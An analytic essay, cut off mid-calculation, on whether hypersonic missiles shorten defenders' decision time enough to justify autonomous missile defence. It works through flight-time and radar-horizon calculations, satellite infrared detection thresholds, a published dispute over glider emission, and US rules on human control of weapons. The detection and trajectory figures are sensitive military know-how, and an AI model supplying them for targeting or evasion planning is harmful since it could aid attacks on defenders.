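# Do hypersonic weapons shorten decision time enough to require autonomous defence?

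## The claim, the missiles and the defender's clock

Hypersonic weapons are missiles that fly at Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound) or faster and can manoeuvre inside the atmosphere. Russia and China have deployed them. *Hypersonic Weapons and International Law* (Heller, 2026) reports that the United States had not done so by February 2026, though its Army planned to field a first battery that year. Countries defend themselves against missiles with networks of satellites, radars and interceptors, and in many of these networks a person has to approve the shot. Some officials and analysts think that by the time a person has understood the data and approved a shot at a hypersonic weapon, the chance to intercept it will have gone. They conclude that machines should decide when to fire.

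Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued for autonomous defence on a podcast in March 2026. He imagined the United States having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to aim at, he said in remarks quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, and an autonomous counterattack in space would carry little risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, goes further. Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reported her view that defending the American homeland against hypersonic salvos requires command and control that makes decisions without human input. Chierici (2025), in *Intent at Hypersonic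 Velocity*, worries about where this leads but accepts that people will have "virtually no window to verify the threat". Chuter (2017), in *Navies must focus on auto EW systems to survive hypersonic missiles*, had already reported one expert's warning that "man-in-the-loop" responses would be unable to cope.

When Michael described the same weapon to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026, he spoke of an interceptor in orbit that might hit a Chinese missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys and multiple munitions, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Those 90 seconds are the window for hitting the rocket while it burns, and a defender who misses it may still have many minutes before the missile lands.

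Wilson, a policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space systems, interviewed experts and reviewed the hypersonics literature in 2021. He found that people who expected an unavoidable military contest with Russia and China tended to rate the missiles as decisive, while people who thought the contest avoidable tended to call them overrated. Neither judgment is much help in estimating how many seconds a radar operator has to respond.

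### How the missiles fly

A ballistic missile fires its rocket for the first few minutes, called the boost phase. The warhead then coasts along an arc that gravity fixes almost entirely, most of it in space, and falls back through the atmosphere. On long flights the arc may peak more than 1,000 km up. Engineers can shorten the flight time by flattening the arc into a depressed trajectory, which is lower than the most energy-efficient path. They can also fit a manoeuvring re-entry vehicle, a warhead that steers after it re-enters the atmosphere.

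A glide vehicle starts on the same kind of rocket. It then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere above Mach 5, using the lift from its own body to stay up and turn. It has no engine, so drag slows it all the way to the target. A hypersonic cruise missile is brought up to speed by a rocket, and then a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air, maintains that speed. Heller puts its cruising altitude between 20 and 30 km. Most ordinary cruise missiles are slower than sound, and they often fly a few tens of metres above the ground or sea.

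The word "hypersonic" is a poor guide to any of this. Intercontinental ballistic warheads have come down at around Mach 20 since the late 1950s, and by the Mach 5 test they are hypersonic weapons too. Heller therefore prefers the US Congressional Budget Office's definition, which adds that the missile must spend most of its flight inside the atmosphere, where it can use aerodynamics to manoeuvre. Even with a better definition the labels slide about. Heller introduces Russia's Kinzhal as a hypersonic cruise missile and a few pages later describes it as an air-launched ballistic missile, derived from the ballistic Iskander. (The second description is the right one.)

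Heller says glide vehicles are no faster than ballistic missiles, and Wilson treats manoeuvrability as their distinguishing feature. A glider's advantages are its lower and less predictable path. Hypersonic weapons are much faster than ordinary cruise missiles. At ranges under 2,000 km, Heller writes, they arrive 9 to 11 times faster than subsonic cruise missiles. Whether hypersonic missiles leave less time therefore depends on which older missile they are compared with.

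### Three different times

Much of the confusion comes from running together three quantities.

- Flight time is the time from the missile's launch to its impact.
- Warning time is the time from the defender's first detection of the missile to its impact.
- Decision time is what remains of the warning time for a person to judge and choose, after subtracting sensing, communication and the interceptor's own flight.

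A missile can shorten warning time without shortening flight time at all. It only has to stay hidden for longer, and a low path does that, because radar beams travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them. The distance beyond which the curve hides a target from a surface radar is the radar horizon:

$$d \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{h_r} + \sqrt{h_t})$$

In this formula, *d* is in kilometres, and the radar height *h_r* and the target height *h_t* are in metres. The constant comes from the geometry of a sphere, with the Earth's radius enlarged by a third because air normally bends radio waves downwards. The formula assumes a smooth Earth and ordinary weather. It also assumes that the heights are small compared with the Earth's radius, so it overstates the distance for a warhead hundreds of kilometres up. The result is only an upper limit, because a radar may be too weak to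 detect a small target at the horizon or may be pointing the wrong way.

A hypersonic cruise missile flying straight at a radar 25 metres above the ground, at a height of 25 km and a speed of 1.5 km per second (roughly Mach 5 at that height), gives the defender about seven and a half minutes' warning. The square roots of the two heights in metres are 5 and about 158, which puts the horizon at about 670 km. For an ordinary cruise missile flying at the same radar at a height of 25 metres, both square roots are 5 and the horizon is 41 km. At 250 metres per second, it flies at a sixth of the hypersonic missile's speed but gives less than half the warning, about two and three-quarter minutes.

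The same geometry makes gliders harder for ground radars to detect early. A ballistic warhead on a high arc rises above the radar's horizon early in its flight, while a glider bound for the same target stays below it for much longer. Citing a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Sayler (2024) writes in *Hypersonic Weapons*, a report for the US Congress, that ground-based radar cannot detect hypersonic weapons until late in their flight. She writes that this delay leaves less time for people to weigh a response and for an interceptor to stop the weapon.

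Infrared sensors on satellites can detect the heat of a rocket during the boost phase, so a defender may have warning within a minute or so of launch, even when no radar can yet detect the missile. Tracking means following an object closely enough to predict its path or aim at it, and this is much harder once a glider has separated from its rocket. Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, said in 2018 that hypersonic targets were 10 to 20 times dimmer than what the United States normally tracked from geostationary orbit. A defender can therefore have plenty of warning of an attack but very little tracking data that a missile battery could use to fire.

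Decision time is smaller again. Suppose, purely for illustration, that forming a track and passing it along takes a minute and that the interceptor needs a minute to reach the missile. The seven and a half minutes against the hypersonic cruise missile shrink to about five and a half. Against the ordinary cruise missile, 45 seconds remain. (The true figures are a little lower, since the interceptor has to meet the missile some way short of the target.)

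### The steps of an engagement

What uses up the time is a chain of seven steps, and most of them do not involve human judgement.

1. Detect. A satellite or radar registers a launch or an object. Machines do this alone.
2. Track. Software joins successive measurements into a path and projects it forward. A short stretch of observation fixes most of the remaining path of a coasting ballistic warhead. A manoeuvring missile can make the projection wrong a few seconds later, so the sensors have to stay on it.
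3. Identify. The defender works out whether the object is a hostile missile, a decoy, a friendly aircraft or an airliner. Software can propose an answer from speed, height and radio identification signals, and in many systems a person confirms it.
4. Assign an interceptor. Software calculates which battery can reach the missile in time and recommends one. An operator can overrule it.
5. Authorise. Someone with the authority to fire approves the engagement. Where a person has to give this approval, the chain stops until it comes. If the operator must first reach a superior, the wait includes that call. Pre-delegation, which is authority to fire that a commander grants in advance under written conditions, removes the call and keeps the operator.
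6. Fly out. The interceptor travels to the meeting point and homes in. Nobody's reaction time matters any more, and no software shortens the trip.
7. Assess. Sensors check whether the interceptor destroyed the missile. If it did not, and time allows, the defender fires again. Late detection may leave room for only a single attempt, Sayler notes.

The Pentagon's rules show how much of this chain can be automated without removing the person. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets to select. The weapon can still acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself in.

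Several complaints about human slowness concern the early steps. Sayler cites analysts who argued in 2019 that the US command-and-control architecture could not process data quickly enough to respond to a hypersonic threat. If so, the remedy is better software in the second, third and fourth steps, and an operator could still approve the shot. In an interview with Pirate Wires, Michael suggested that AI might distinguish decoys from missiles and choose the weapon to suit the trajectory. Both tasks come before authorisation, although he also wants the firing itself automated.

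### Who fires if nobody speaks

The fifth step can be arranged in three ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the system fires. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With what American officials call a "human out of the loop", the system fires with nobody supervising it. An autonomous defence selects incoming targets and fires at them without a person approving each shot, so the term covers the last two arrangements.

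If the operator freezes or is still reading the screen, a system with a human in the loop launches no interceptor, while one with a human on the loop launches anyway. Moving the human from in the loop to on the loop therefore saves the interception when the human is slow, but it does much less to preserve the human's judgement, because a veto also takes time. The Department of Defense requires that the operator of a supervised system be able to step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but if a person has too few seconds to approve a shot, it is hard to see how the same person has enough to recognise a mistaken one and stop it.

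Advocates of autonomous defence disagree about how much human involvement to keep. Porter asks for decisions without human input. Dan Wald, who directs artificial intelligence at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, described a milder change to a missile-defence symposium in August 2025. According to Defense One (2025), people would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would supervise the firing.

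American policy permits more autonomy than people often suppose. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the phrase to the directive's semi-autonomous category, but the two don't match exactly. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, so one decision could presumably cover a whole raid.

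The US Department of Defense normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks (those with more missiles or drones than the defence can handle at once). The exemption covers local defence against objects such as missiles, not against people, and the ordinary testing rules still apply. US policy therefore already allows most of what the advocates want for a ship or an air base. A national shield with interceptors in orbit is less clearly "local defence".

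These categories may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the case for autonomous defence against hypersonic weapons has four premises.

1. Hypersonic missiles cut the time available to the defender.
2. The time that remains is less than a person needs.
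3. A machine would decide acceptably well.
4. Nothing else would buy the time back.

The conclusion needs all of these premises, but advocates usually argue for the first and assume the rest. The first premise compares decision times and the second sets a threshold, so either can be true without the other. A missile that cuts decision time from twenty minutes to ten satisfies the first but perhaps not the second. The ordinary cruise missile in the radar example comes closer to satisfying the second, though it has no bearing on the first. If a defence needs automatic fire against that cruise missile, the need existed before anyone built a glide vehicle.

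The second premise also has a lower bound that its advocates rarely mention. Call the decision time *D*, the time a person needs *h*, and the time a machine needs *m*. Removing the person rescues an interception only when

$$m \le D < h$$

The argument for autonomous defence applies only when *D* is between *m* and *h*. If *D* is larger than *h*, a person can decide in time. If *D* is smaller than *m*, or negative because the interceptor could not have arrived in time anyway, the machine fails too. The size of this range depends heavily on *h*, which is partly a matter of procedure. An operator who only has to confirm that a fast inbound track meets written conditions may need a few seconds. One who has to consult a headquarters, or work out what an adversary intends, may need several minutes. A saturation attack increases *h* further because the same few people have to handle many tracks.

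On the third premise, Michael's view that firing at an object in space carries little risk conflicts with Anthropic's argument, reported by SecurityWeek, that even the best current AI is too unreliable to run a weapon with full autonomy. Their arguments partly concern different systems, since an automatic defence can run on fixed rules about speed, height and heading, without anything like Anthropic's chatbot. Chierici's worries apply more directly. Software that has learned from past data can fail in conditions unlike that data, and there is little data from real hypersonic attacks. People also over-trust automated advice, so a hurried operator may approve whatever the machine proposes, which adds delay but no judgement. But he concedes that a sensor may be unlikely to confuse an airliner with an object at Mach 5, because the two look so different to it. This is less reassuring for a defence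 that must also deal with slower missiles and drones in the same sky.

The fourth premise gets the least attention. A defender who can track the missile earlier, from satellites or from radars placed further forward, gains warning time. Pre-delegation shortens *h* by removing the call to a superior. Decision aids can speed up the steps before authorisation while leaving the choice with a person, and some evidence suggests they help. Chierici describes a US Air Force exercise in which officers fought a simulated conflict twice, once with traditional methods and once with an AI system that suggested courses of action. With the system, they produced three times as many workable solutions in the same time, at an error rate the Air Force described as on a par with that of humans, and the officers still chose which solutions to use. Planning a battle differs from approving an interception with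 45 seconds to go, so the exercise is only weak evidence that such aids would help in missile defence.

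## An intercontinental glider against early-warning satellites

In February 2019 a Senate committee asked the commander of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, how long a Russian hypersonic weapon would take to reach the United States. He answered that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and that a hypersonic weapon, "depending on the design, could be half of that". That December Russia put into service Avangard, a glide vehicle launched on an old SS-19 intercontinental missile. If he was right, hypersonic missiles cut the defender's time most in an intercontinental attack, where the stakes are highest.

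His answer was misleading. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) simulated a glider's flight from western Russia to the eastern United States and found that it takes about 25 minutes. A glider could arrive in 15 minutes only if it were launched much closer to its target. A ballistic missile launched from the same point, for instance from a submarine in the Pacific, would save as much time.

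### Why the glider is not faster

Tracy and Wright modelled their glider on the HTV-2, an experimental vehicle that the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA flew in 2010 and 2011. It has a mass of 1,000 kg and a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, so it generates 2.6 newtons of lift for every newton of drag. An airliner's ratio is 15 or more. They put the glider on a Minotaur IV, the rocket that had launched the real HTV-2, and compared it with a ballistic warhead of equal mass on an identical rocket.

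The simulated glider leaves the atmosphere, falls back into it at 7.1 km per second and slows to 6.1 km per second as it pulls up into level flight. The glide begins 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site and at a height of 49 km.

From there on, drag slows it continuously. To stay level, the glider needs enough lift to carry its weight, less whatever its curved path around the Earth already offsets. At orbital speed, about 7.9 km per second, the curve offsets everything and the vehicle needs no lift. At 6 km per second it offsets 58 percent, so lift has to carry the other 42 percent, and the glider pays for that lift in drag. As it slows it needs more lift, which means more drag. Ignoring the small energy gain from losing height, the speed *v* after a glide of length *s* follows from

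$$1-\frac{v^2}{v_c^2}=\left(1-\frac{v_0^2}{v_c^2}\right)e^{2s/(\lambda r)}$$

where *v₀* is the speed at the start of the glide, *v_c* is orbital speed, *λ* is the lift-to-drag ratio and *r* is the distance to the Earth's centre, about 6,400 km. For a start at 6 km per second, the bracket is 0.42. After 6,000 km the exponential factor is 2.05, so the left side is 0.86 and the speed is 2.9 km per second. Tracy and Wright, who solved six equations of motion numerically, also found that the speed halves over 6,000 km.

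A ballistic warhead avoids nearly all of this, but its most energy-efficient path is a long detour through space. A depressed trajectory removes much of the detour and still keeps the warhead out of the air for most of the flight. In Tracy and Wright's results, the depressed trajectory is the quickest at every distance from 6,000 to 8,500 km, followed by the glider and then the efficient ballistic path. On a rough reading of their plot, the depressed flight takes a little over 20 minutes. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) calculates both ballistic paths for a real route, the 7,500 km from Russia's Vypolzovo missile field to Washington.

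| Missile | Height of the path | Approximate flight time, western Russia to eastern US |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic, most efficient path | peaks at 1,370 km | 30 minutes |
| Glide vehicle | glides at 50 km and below | 25 minutes |
| Ballistic, depressed trajectory | peaks at 300 km | 21 minutes |

The glider's figure comes from Tracy and Wright, and the other two come from Wright and Fetter. The rockets therefore differ, and a difference of a minute means little. But none of the three flight times is close to 15 minutes.

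The formula also gives a rough breakdown of the four minutes the glider loses to the depressed missile. Over a glide of about 4,400 km, the speed lost in the pull-up adds a little under two minutes, and drag during the glide adds about as much again. A better aerodynamic shape would recover very little of this. Raising the lift-to-drag ratio from 2.6 to 3 in the formula saves less than half a minute on this route. In *Quantification of Hypersonic Missile Capabilities using the Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Simulator*, the manual for a web simulator that uses the same equations, Tracy, Wright and colleagues regard ratios above about 3 as unrealistic.

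If anything, Tracy and Wright's comparison favours the glider, because they assumed a ballistic warhead as heavy as the glide vehicle. A modern nuclear warhead in its re-entry shell may have half that mass or less. They calculate that the same rocket, carrying 500 kg on a depressed trajectory, covers 8,500 km in about 21 minutes.

Russia might not fly its ballistic missiles on a depressed trajectory, which Wright and Fetter estimate would reduce their payload by a fifth. A defender who thinks it unlikely should compare the glider with a missile on the efficient path. In that comparison, the glider shortens a thirty-minute flight by about five minutes, a much smaller reduction than the Senate heard about.

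### What the satellites detect

Ground radars detect a glider late, which could still leave the defender less time if nothing else detected it sooner. But the United States has used infrared satellites to watch for missile launches since the 1970s, first with the Defense Support Program (DSP) and, from 2011, with the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS).

Early-warning satellites first detect the heat of the rocket. An intercontinental glider needs the same sort of booster as a ballistic missile, and its exhaust plume is equally bright, above 1,000 kilowatts per steradian. (A steradian is a unit of solid angle, so this measures the power radiated in a given direction, regardless of the sensor's distance.) *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) assumes that an intercontinental missile burns for three minutes. On that assumption, a satellite can see the brightest part of the flight, its first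 three minutes, whatever the rocket is carrying.

After burnout, a ballistic warhead coasts through space at less than 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. A glider gets much hotter because it flies through air, which piles up in a shock wave in front of it and heats its skin until the skin radiates heat as fast as it absorbs it. Vladimir Putin has called Avangard a "ball of fire". Tracy and Wright used a standard heating formula to calculate temperatures across the upper surface, which faces the satellite, for a glider at 5.4 km per second. They got values from about 1,300 to nearly 2,000 kelvin and used them to calculate the glider's infrared emission.

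They then needed to know how faint a source the satellites can detect. The true thresholds are secret, so they used estimates. For DSP they took 20 kilowatts per steradian, which the physicists Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol estimated from the satellites' record of detecting Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. DSP works in a narrow band, at wavelengths of 2.69 to 2.95 micrometres, where the atmosphere blocks most of the radiation from the ground. For SBIRS they took 6 kilowatts per steradian in a wider band, 1.4 to 3.0 micrometres. That figure comes from a 2004 American Physical Society study of a hypothetical sensor similar to SBIRS, which could also locate a source that faint to within 300 metres.

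At 6 km per second, the simulated glider exceeded both thresholds, emitting about 43 kilowatts per steradian in the DSP band and about 370 in the SBIRS band. It stayed above the DSP threshold for the first 19 minutes of the glide, covering about three-quarters of its maximum range, until it had slowed to 3.5 km per second. It stayed above the SBIRS threshold until it had slowed to 1.6 km per second, when it was no longer hypersonic.

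Once a glider that slow dropped out of view, it could go only about 400 km further, or 200 km to the side, so the area still under threat would be about the size of Pennsylvania. Ground radars could take over tracking at around the same time, because the glider would be within a few hundred kilometres of its target.

Griffin's remark about the dimness of hypersonic targets does not contradict these results. Tracy and Wright argue that the remark compares the targets with rocket plumes, and that a target can be much dimmer than a plume and still bright enough to detect.

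### The correction

However, in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, Candler and Leyva (2022) recalculated the airflow around the same shape with far more detailed software and found two main errors in the heating calculation.

One was the angle of attack, which is how far the vehicle tilts its nose up into the oncoming air. Working backwards from Tracy and Wright's temperatures, Candler and Leyva inferred an angle of 5.5 degrees. At that angle the lift-to-drag ratio is 0.4 rather than 2.6, and the glider could not hold level flight. The shape reaches about 2.6 only at 14 degrees. With the nose that high, the upper surface, which is the side a satellite overhead would see, is turned away from the airflow and stays much cooler.

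The other error was in the heating formula itself. Its original developers had fitted the turbulent-flow version to just two Space Shuttle cases, both slower than this glider and at much steeper angles. Candler and Leyva expected smooth rather than turbulent flow over the top of the glider at these heights, and found that the formula gave temperatures that were much too high. Their software had matched nearly all of the Shuttle's flight measurements to within 100 kelvin.

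They also found that the assumed ballistic coefficient, the ratio of a vehicle's mass to its drag area, was almost three times too high. The corrected glider flies higher, at 57 km instead of 50, where the air is thinner and heats it less. The estimates for a glider at 6 km per second fell as follows, in kilowatts per steradian:

| | DSP band | SBIRS band |
|---|---|---|
| Tracy and Wright | 43 | 370 |
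| Candler and Leyva, same height | 4.9 | 29 |
| Candler and Leyva, corrected height | 2.95 | 22.1 |
| Estimated detection threshold | 20 | 6 |

With the correction, the glider is far too faint for DSP to detect, so Tracy and Wright's claim about these older satellites is wrong. It is still three to five times brighter than the SBIRS detection threshold.

Tracy and Wright (2023), in a response also titled *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, accepted the new aerodynamic data as an improvement but stressed that SBIRS, the more relevant system, could still detect the glider. They also compared Candler and Leyva's results with a 2019 study by Niu and colleagues, which examined the same shape with similar software. At 5.4 km per second and a similar angle of attack, Niu and colleagues found an emission of about 100 kilowatts per steradian in the SBIRS band, while Candler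 and Leyva's figure for that speed is about 18. Niu's glider was flying about 5 km lower, in denser air, which explains part of the difference but apparently not all of it, and nobody has yet explained the rest.

The lower figure matters most late in the flight. Candler and Leyva found that emission falls almost linearly as the glider slows from 6 to 3 km per second. A line through their values at 6 and 5.4 km per second reaches the SBIRS threshold at about 3.6 km per second, more than twice the speed at which Tracy and Wright had expected SBIRS to lose the glider. This estimate is rough because one of the two values was read from a plot. On the route from western Russia to the eastern United States, the drag formula gives a speed of a little over 4 km per second at the end of the glide, so SBIRS would keep the glider in view until its dive, but by a small margin. On a longer route, or after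 hard turns, the satellites could lose the glider with well over 1,000 km still to fly, and the area of uncertainty would then be many times the size of Pennsylvania.

Tracy and Wright had blamed exaggerated claims about hypersonic weapons on Pentagon officials who wanted money for them. Candler and Leyva said their own results disproved this and that the Department of Defense, which had funded their software, had not influenced the work. The emission figures can't establish the officials' motives, but they do show that "nearly invisible", a description that had appeared in *The New York Times*, is wrong for an American defender with SBIRS, even with Candler and Leyva's much dimmer glider.

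### Notice of the attack, but not of the target

The correction barely changes the flight times, because a glider with a lower ballistic coefficient glides higher, where the thinner air gives it almost exactly the same drag. It also does not affect detection of the launch, because the rocket and its plume are unchanged. If the launch is detected after a minute, an American defender has about 24 minutes' warning of a glider from western Russia, compared with 29 for a ballistic missile on the efficient path and 20 for one on a depressed trajectory.

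The aerospace engineer Iain Boyd concedes most of this in his rebuttal of Tracy and Wright, *In support of US hypersonic system development* (Defense News, 2021). He accepts that long-range gliders may take longer than ballistic missiles and that existing satellites may be able to detect them, but he objects that gliders are harder to track. A ballistic missile's path looks like a straight line from above, even on a depressed trajectory, whereas a glider can turn, so the defender has to track it the whole way. In a salvo that mixes both kinds of missile, the launches look alike, so the defender has to track every missile in detail to find out which ones will turn.

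Tracy and colleagues measured how much a turn could matter. They simulated an Avangard-like glider launched from Kozelsk, an SS-19 base southwest of Moscow, on a course for the missile silos around Minot in North Dakota, 8,000 km away. It coasts for half the distance, pulls up and begins to glide over northeastern Canada at 6 km per second. Minot is then 3,000 km off, but the glider has enough speed for about 7,000 km. By turning, it could reach practically any point in the continental United States, including Washington, Los Angeles and the other silo fields in Montana and Wyoming. According to the drag formula, the remaining flight to Minot takes about nine minutes. (Tracy and colleagues give nine minutes for the whole 7,000 km, which would require 13 km per second and must be a slip.)

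American analysts would know the destination of a ballistic missile on the same course soon after launch. They would also know within minutes that Russia had launched something if it were a glider, but two-thirds of the way through the flight they still could not tell whether the target was nuclear silos or the capital. The number of possible targets falls as the glider slows and settles on a course. Turning also uses up range and lengthens the flight, so manoeuvres that hide the target for longer also give the defenders more time.

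In Wright and Fetter's timeline for an attack on the United States, satellites detect the plume about one minute after launch. Over the next three minutes, crews at several command posts work out the launch site, the type of booster and its path, and at the fourth minute they report how confident they are that North America is under attack. Radars confirm an ordinary ballistic missile attack at about the tenth minute, but they would confirm a glider attack much later. A ground-level radar can't see a glider flying at a height of 45 km until it is about 900 km away, so a radar near the target would detect it roughly four minutes before impact. Radars further north might detect it as it passes.

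Automation could shorten the three minutes of analysis and help follow dozens of tracks at once. But after those three minutes, the crews are mostly waiting for information. About 20 minutes of flight remain, plenty of time for a person to approve a shot, and software cannot calculate a turn that the glider has not yet made. The United States also has little to fire at the glider while it crosses the Arctic, because American interceptors against intercontinental missiles work above the atmosphere. Continuous tracking would help more, and the United States hopes to get it from new satellites in lower orbits. What a president could do in 20 minutes, without being sure of the target, is a separate problem.

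### Defenders with fewer satellites

All this assumes a satellite detects the launch. Russia has operated early-warning satellites since the 1970s, with thinner coverage than the American system. China started much later. In 2021 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* still described China's infrared satellites as under development, but Tracy and colleagues now count China among the countries that deploy them.

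A poor sensor may be good enough to detect a launch. The plume of a large rocket is at least fifty times brighter than the estimated detection threshold of DSP, a 1970s design. A gap in coverage is more dangerous than low sensitivity, because a defender with no satellite covering the launch site won't know about the launch until a radar detects the missile.

In that situation, a glider greatly shortens the warning. Wright and Fetter write that radars detect ballistic warheads on the efficient path at 4,000 to 5,000 km and can confirm an attack about 20 minutes before impact. If only a radar near its target detected a glider, the defender would have the same four minutes as above. But a ballistic missile on a depressed path would shorten the warning nearly as much. With a peak altitude of 300 km, it would rise above the horizon of a radar near the target at a distance of about 2,000 km, and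 at 7 km per second it would arrive about five minutes later.

Four minutes is enough for an operator to confirm that a track meets written conditions, but probably too little for a chain of consultations. The claim that hypersonic weapons leave too little time is therefore strong for a country in this position. Another satellite seems the better remedy, because it would restore about 20 minutes of warning, while an automatic defence would still have only four minutes.

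The United States has concentrated on gliders with ranges of a few thousand kilometres, so an American attack of this kind on Russia or China is not in prospect. In its survey of American, Russian and Chinese programmes, the Union of Concerned Scientists singled out only Avangard as intercontinental. For now, gaps in Russian and Chinese satellite coverage matter more for detecting regional gliders and submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

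### Over the South Pole, or out of orbit

An attacker can also go round the sensors. A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down with a braking rocket before it completes a full circle. The Soviet Union declared one operational in 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982. American radars faced north, towards the shortest route from the Soviet Union, so a warhead in orbit could avoid them by arriving from the south.

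The southern route is about 30,000 km long, too far for a ballistic missile. A weapon travelling at the orbital speed of 7.8 km per second takes a little over an hour to cover it, so defenders have about twice the usual warning if their satellites detect the launch and they understand what it is. The United States also closed the southern gap in its ground radar coverage with a large radar in Florida, which began operating in 1969 and is still running.

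Wright and Fetter calculate that a warhead in a partial orbit at 120 km would take 18.5 minutes to fly the northern route from Vypolzovo to Washington, two and a half minutes less than on the depressed trajectory. But the rocket can carry only 45 percent of the payload it could send along the efficient path, and the braking rocket takes up part of that. Radar detection range drops to perhaps 1,000 km at such a low altitude. The defender cannot predict the target accurately until the braking rocket stops firing, which may be two minutes before impact.

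In 2021 China combined the two ideas. It reportedly sent an object around the Earth that released a hypersonic glide vehicle, which re-entered the atmosphere and dived at a target on the ground. Wright and Fetter disagree with the view, common in the alarm that followed, that this was a new order of threat. They point out that China had flown a space plane in 2020 that used similar technology. The short flight time in their calculation comes from the low orbit. A glide at the end would add uncertainty about the target, but drag would slow the weapon.

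Wright and Fetter take one version much more seriously, a weapon that passes for a satellite. Satellites and radars would detect the launch and track the object in orbit, but nobody on the defending side would know what it was. The first sign of an attack would be the firing of its braking rocket. A US Air Force study in 1976 estimated that the rocket would burn for about a minute and that re-entry would take another minute and a half to two minutes, which leaves about three minutes of warning. Wright and Fetter think that only a country convinced that nuclear war was coming anyway would risk such an attack. Keeping nuclear weapons in orbit would also break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

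Three minutes may well be too little time for people to identify the object and agree on a response, so the second premise of the case for autonomous defence is plausible here. The third, that a machine would decide acceptably well, is much harder to defend. Returning spacecraft, including the American X-37B and China's space plane, brake in the same way, so an automatic defence would have to distinguish them from a weapon on the evidence of a one-minute burn and the start of a descent. It would be better to identify a weapon earlier, while it is still in orbit. There is not yet a technical way to establish whether a satellite is carrying a nuclear warhead, but Wright and Fetter note that methods have been proposed.

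## A regional glider against radars and land-based interceptors

China's DF-17 is a medium-range missile that carries a glide vehicle instead of an ordinary warhead. China declared it operational in October 2019. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons: Vulnerability to Missile Defenses and Comparison to MaRVs*, cite reports that it flies 1,200 km at Mach 5 to Mach 10. (MaRVs are manoeuvring re-entry vehicles.) The Congressional Research Service, in a May 2026 primer, puts the range at 1,500 to 2,000 km and expects such gliders to help China threaten American forces in the Indo-Pacific.

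An air base within that range has less time than Washington would have against Avangard. A 2,000 km flight would take about 15 minutes, according to a rough calculation with Wright and Tracy's formulas. But the base may have interceptors that work inside the atmosphere, where the glider flies.

### Twelve minutes and six minutes

The best-known estimate of how much a regional glider shortens the defender's warning time comes from *Hypersonic Missile Nonproliferation* (RAND, 2017), by Richard Speier and three colleagues. In a passage quoted in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019), it estimates that a radar on the surface of a smooth Earth would detect a ballistic warhead with a range of 3,000 km about 12 minutes before impact, but a glide vehicle only about 6 minutes before.

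Both figures are easy to reproduce for a radar standing at the target. An object at height *h* comes over the horizon at a distance *d* given by

$$\cos\frac{d}{R}=\frac{R}{R+h}$$

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and the angle *d/R* is in radians. (Unlike the square-root formula, this one holds for objects hundreds of kilometres up, though it ignores the slight bending of radio waves.) On its most efficient path, the ballistic warhead climbs to about 650 km. It comes over the radar's horizon when it is 2,300 km away and 450 km up, still climbing, and then needs almost 12 minutes to reach the target. A glider at 40 km stays hidden until it is about 710 km away, or 820 km if the bending is included. At an average of 2 to 2.3 km per second from there, it arrives about six minutes later.

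The geometry is right, but the comparison uses a ballistic missile on the path that gives a radar the most warning. An attacker who wanted to give less warning could choose a flatter path. Wright and Tracy consider ballistic missiles whose rockets burn out while climbing at 40, 30 or 20 degrees to the horizontal, where 40 is close to the most efficient angle. For a range of 2,000 km, the same geometry gives a radar at the target about 10 minutes' warning at 40 degrees, 7.7 minutes at 30 degrees and 5.6 minutes at 20 degrees. A glider gives about as much warning as the 20-degree missile. The flatter path requires a bigger rocket, but it uses old technology.

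The 12 minutes also depend on a radar that can detect a warhead 2,300 km away. Large early-warning radars can do that, but an air-defence battery's radar generally can't, so the advantage of the high ballistic arc largely disappears for such a radar.

Finally, the estimate is for a radar working alone. A satellite that detects the launch after a minute gives the base up to 14 minutes' warning, enough for the crew to be at their consoles with the radar searching the right part of the sky. Radars placed closer to the enemy also add warning, because the glider passes them first.

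### A time budget for an air base

Suppose a glider is heading for an air base at Mach 8 and a height of 35 km, about where Wright and Tracy's formulas put a glider of that speed. Mach 8 at that height is roughly 2.4 km per second. The base's truck-mounted radar has its antenna 5 metres above the ground, so by the square-root formula the glider crosses the radar horizon 780 km away. At constant speed it would arrive 325 seconds later, just under five and a half minutes.

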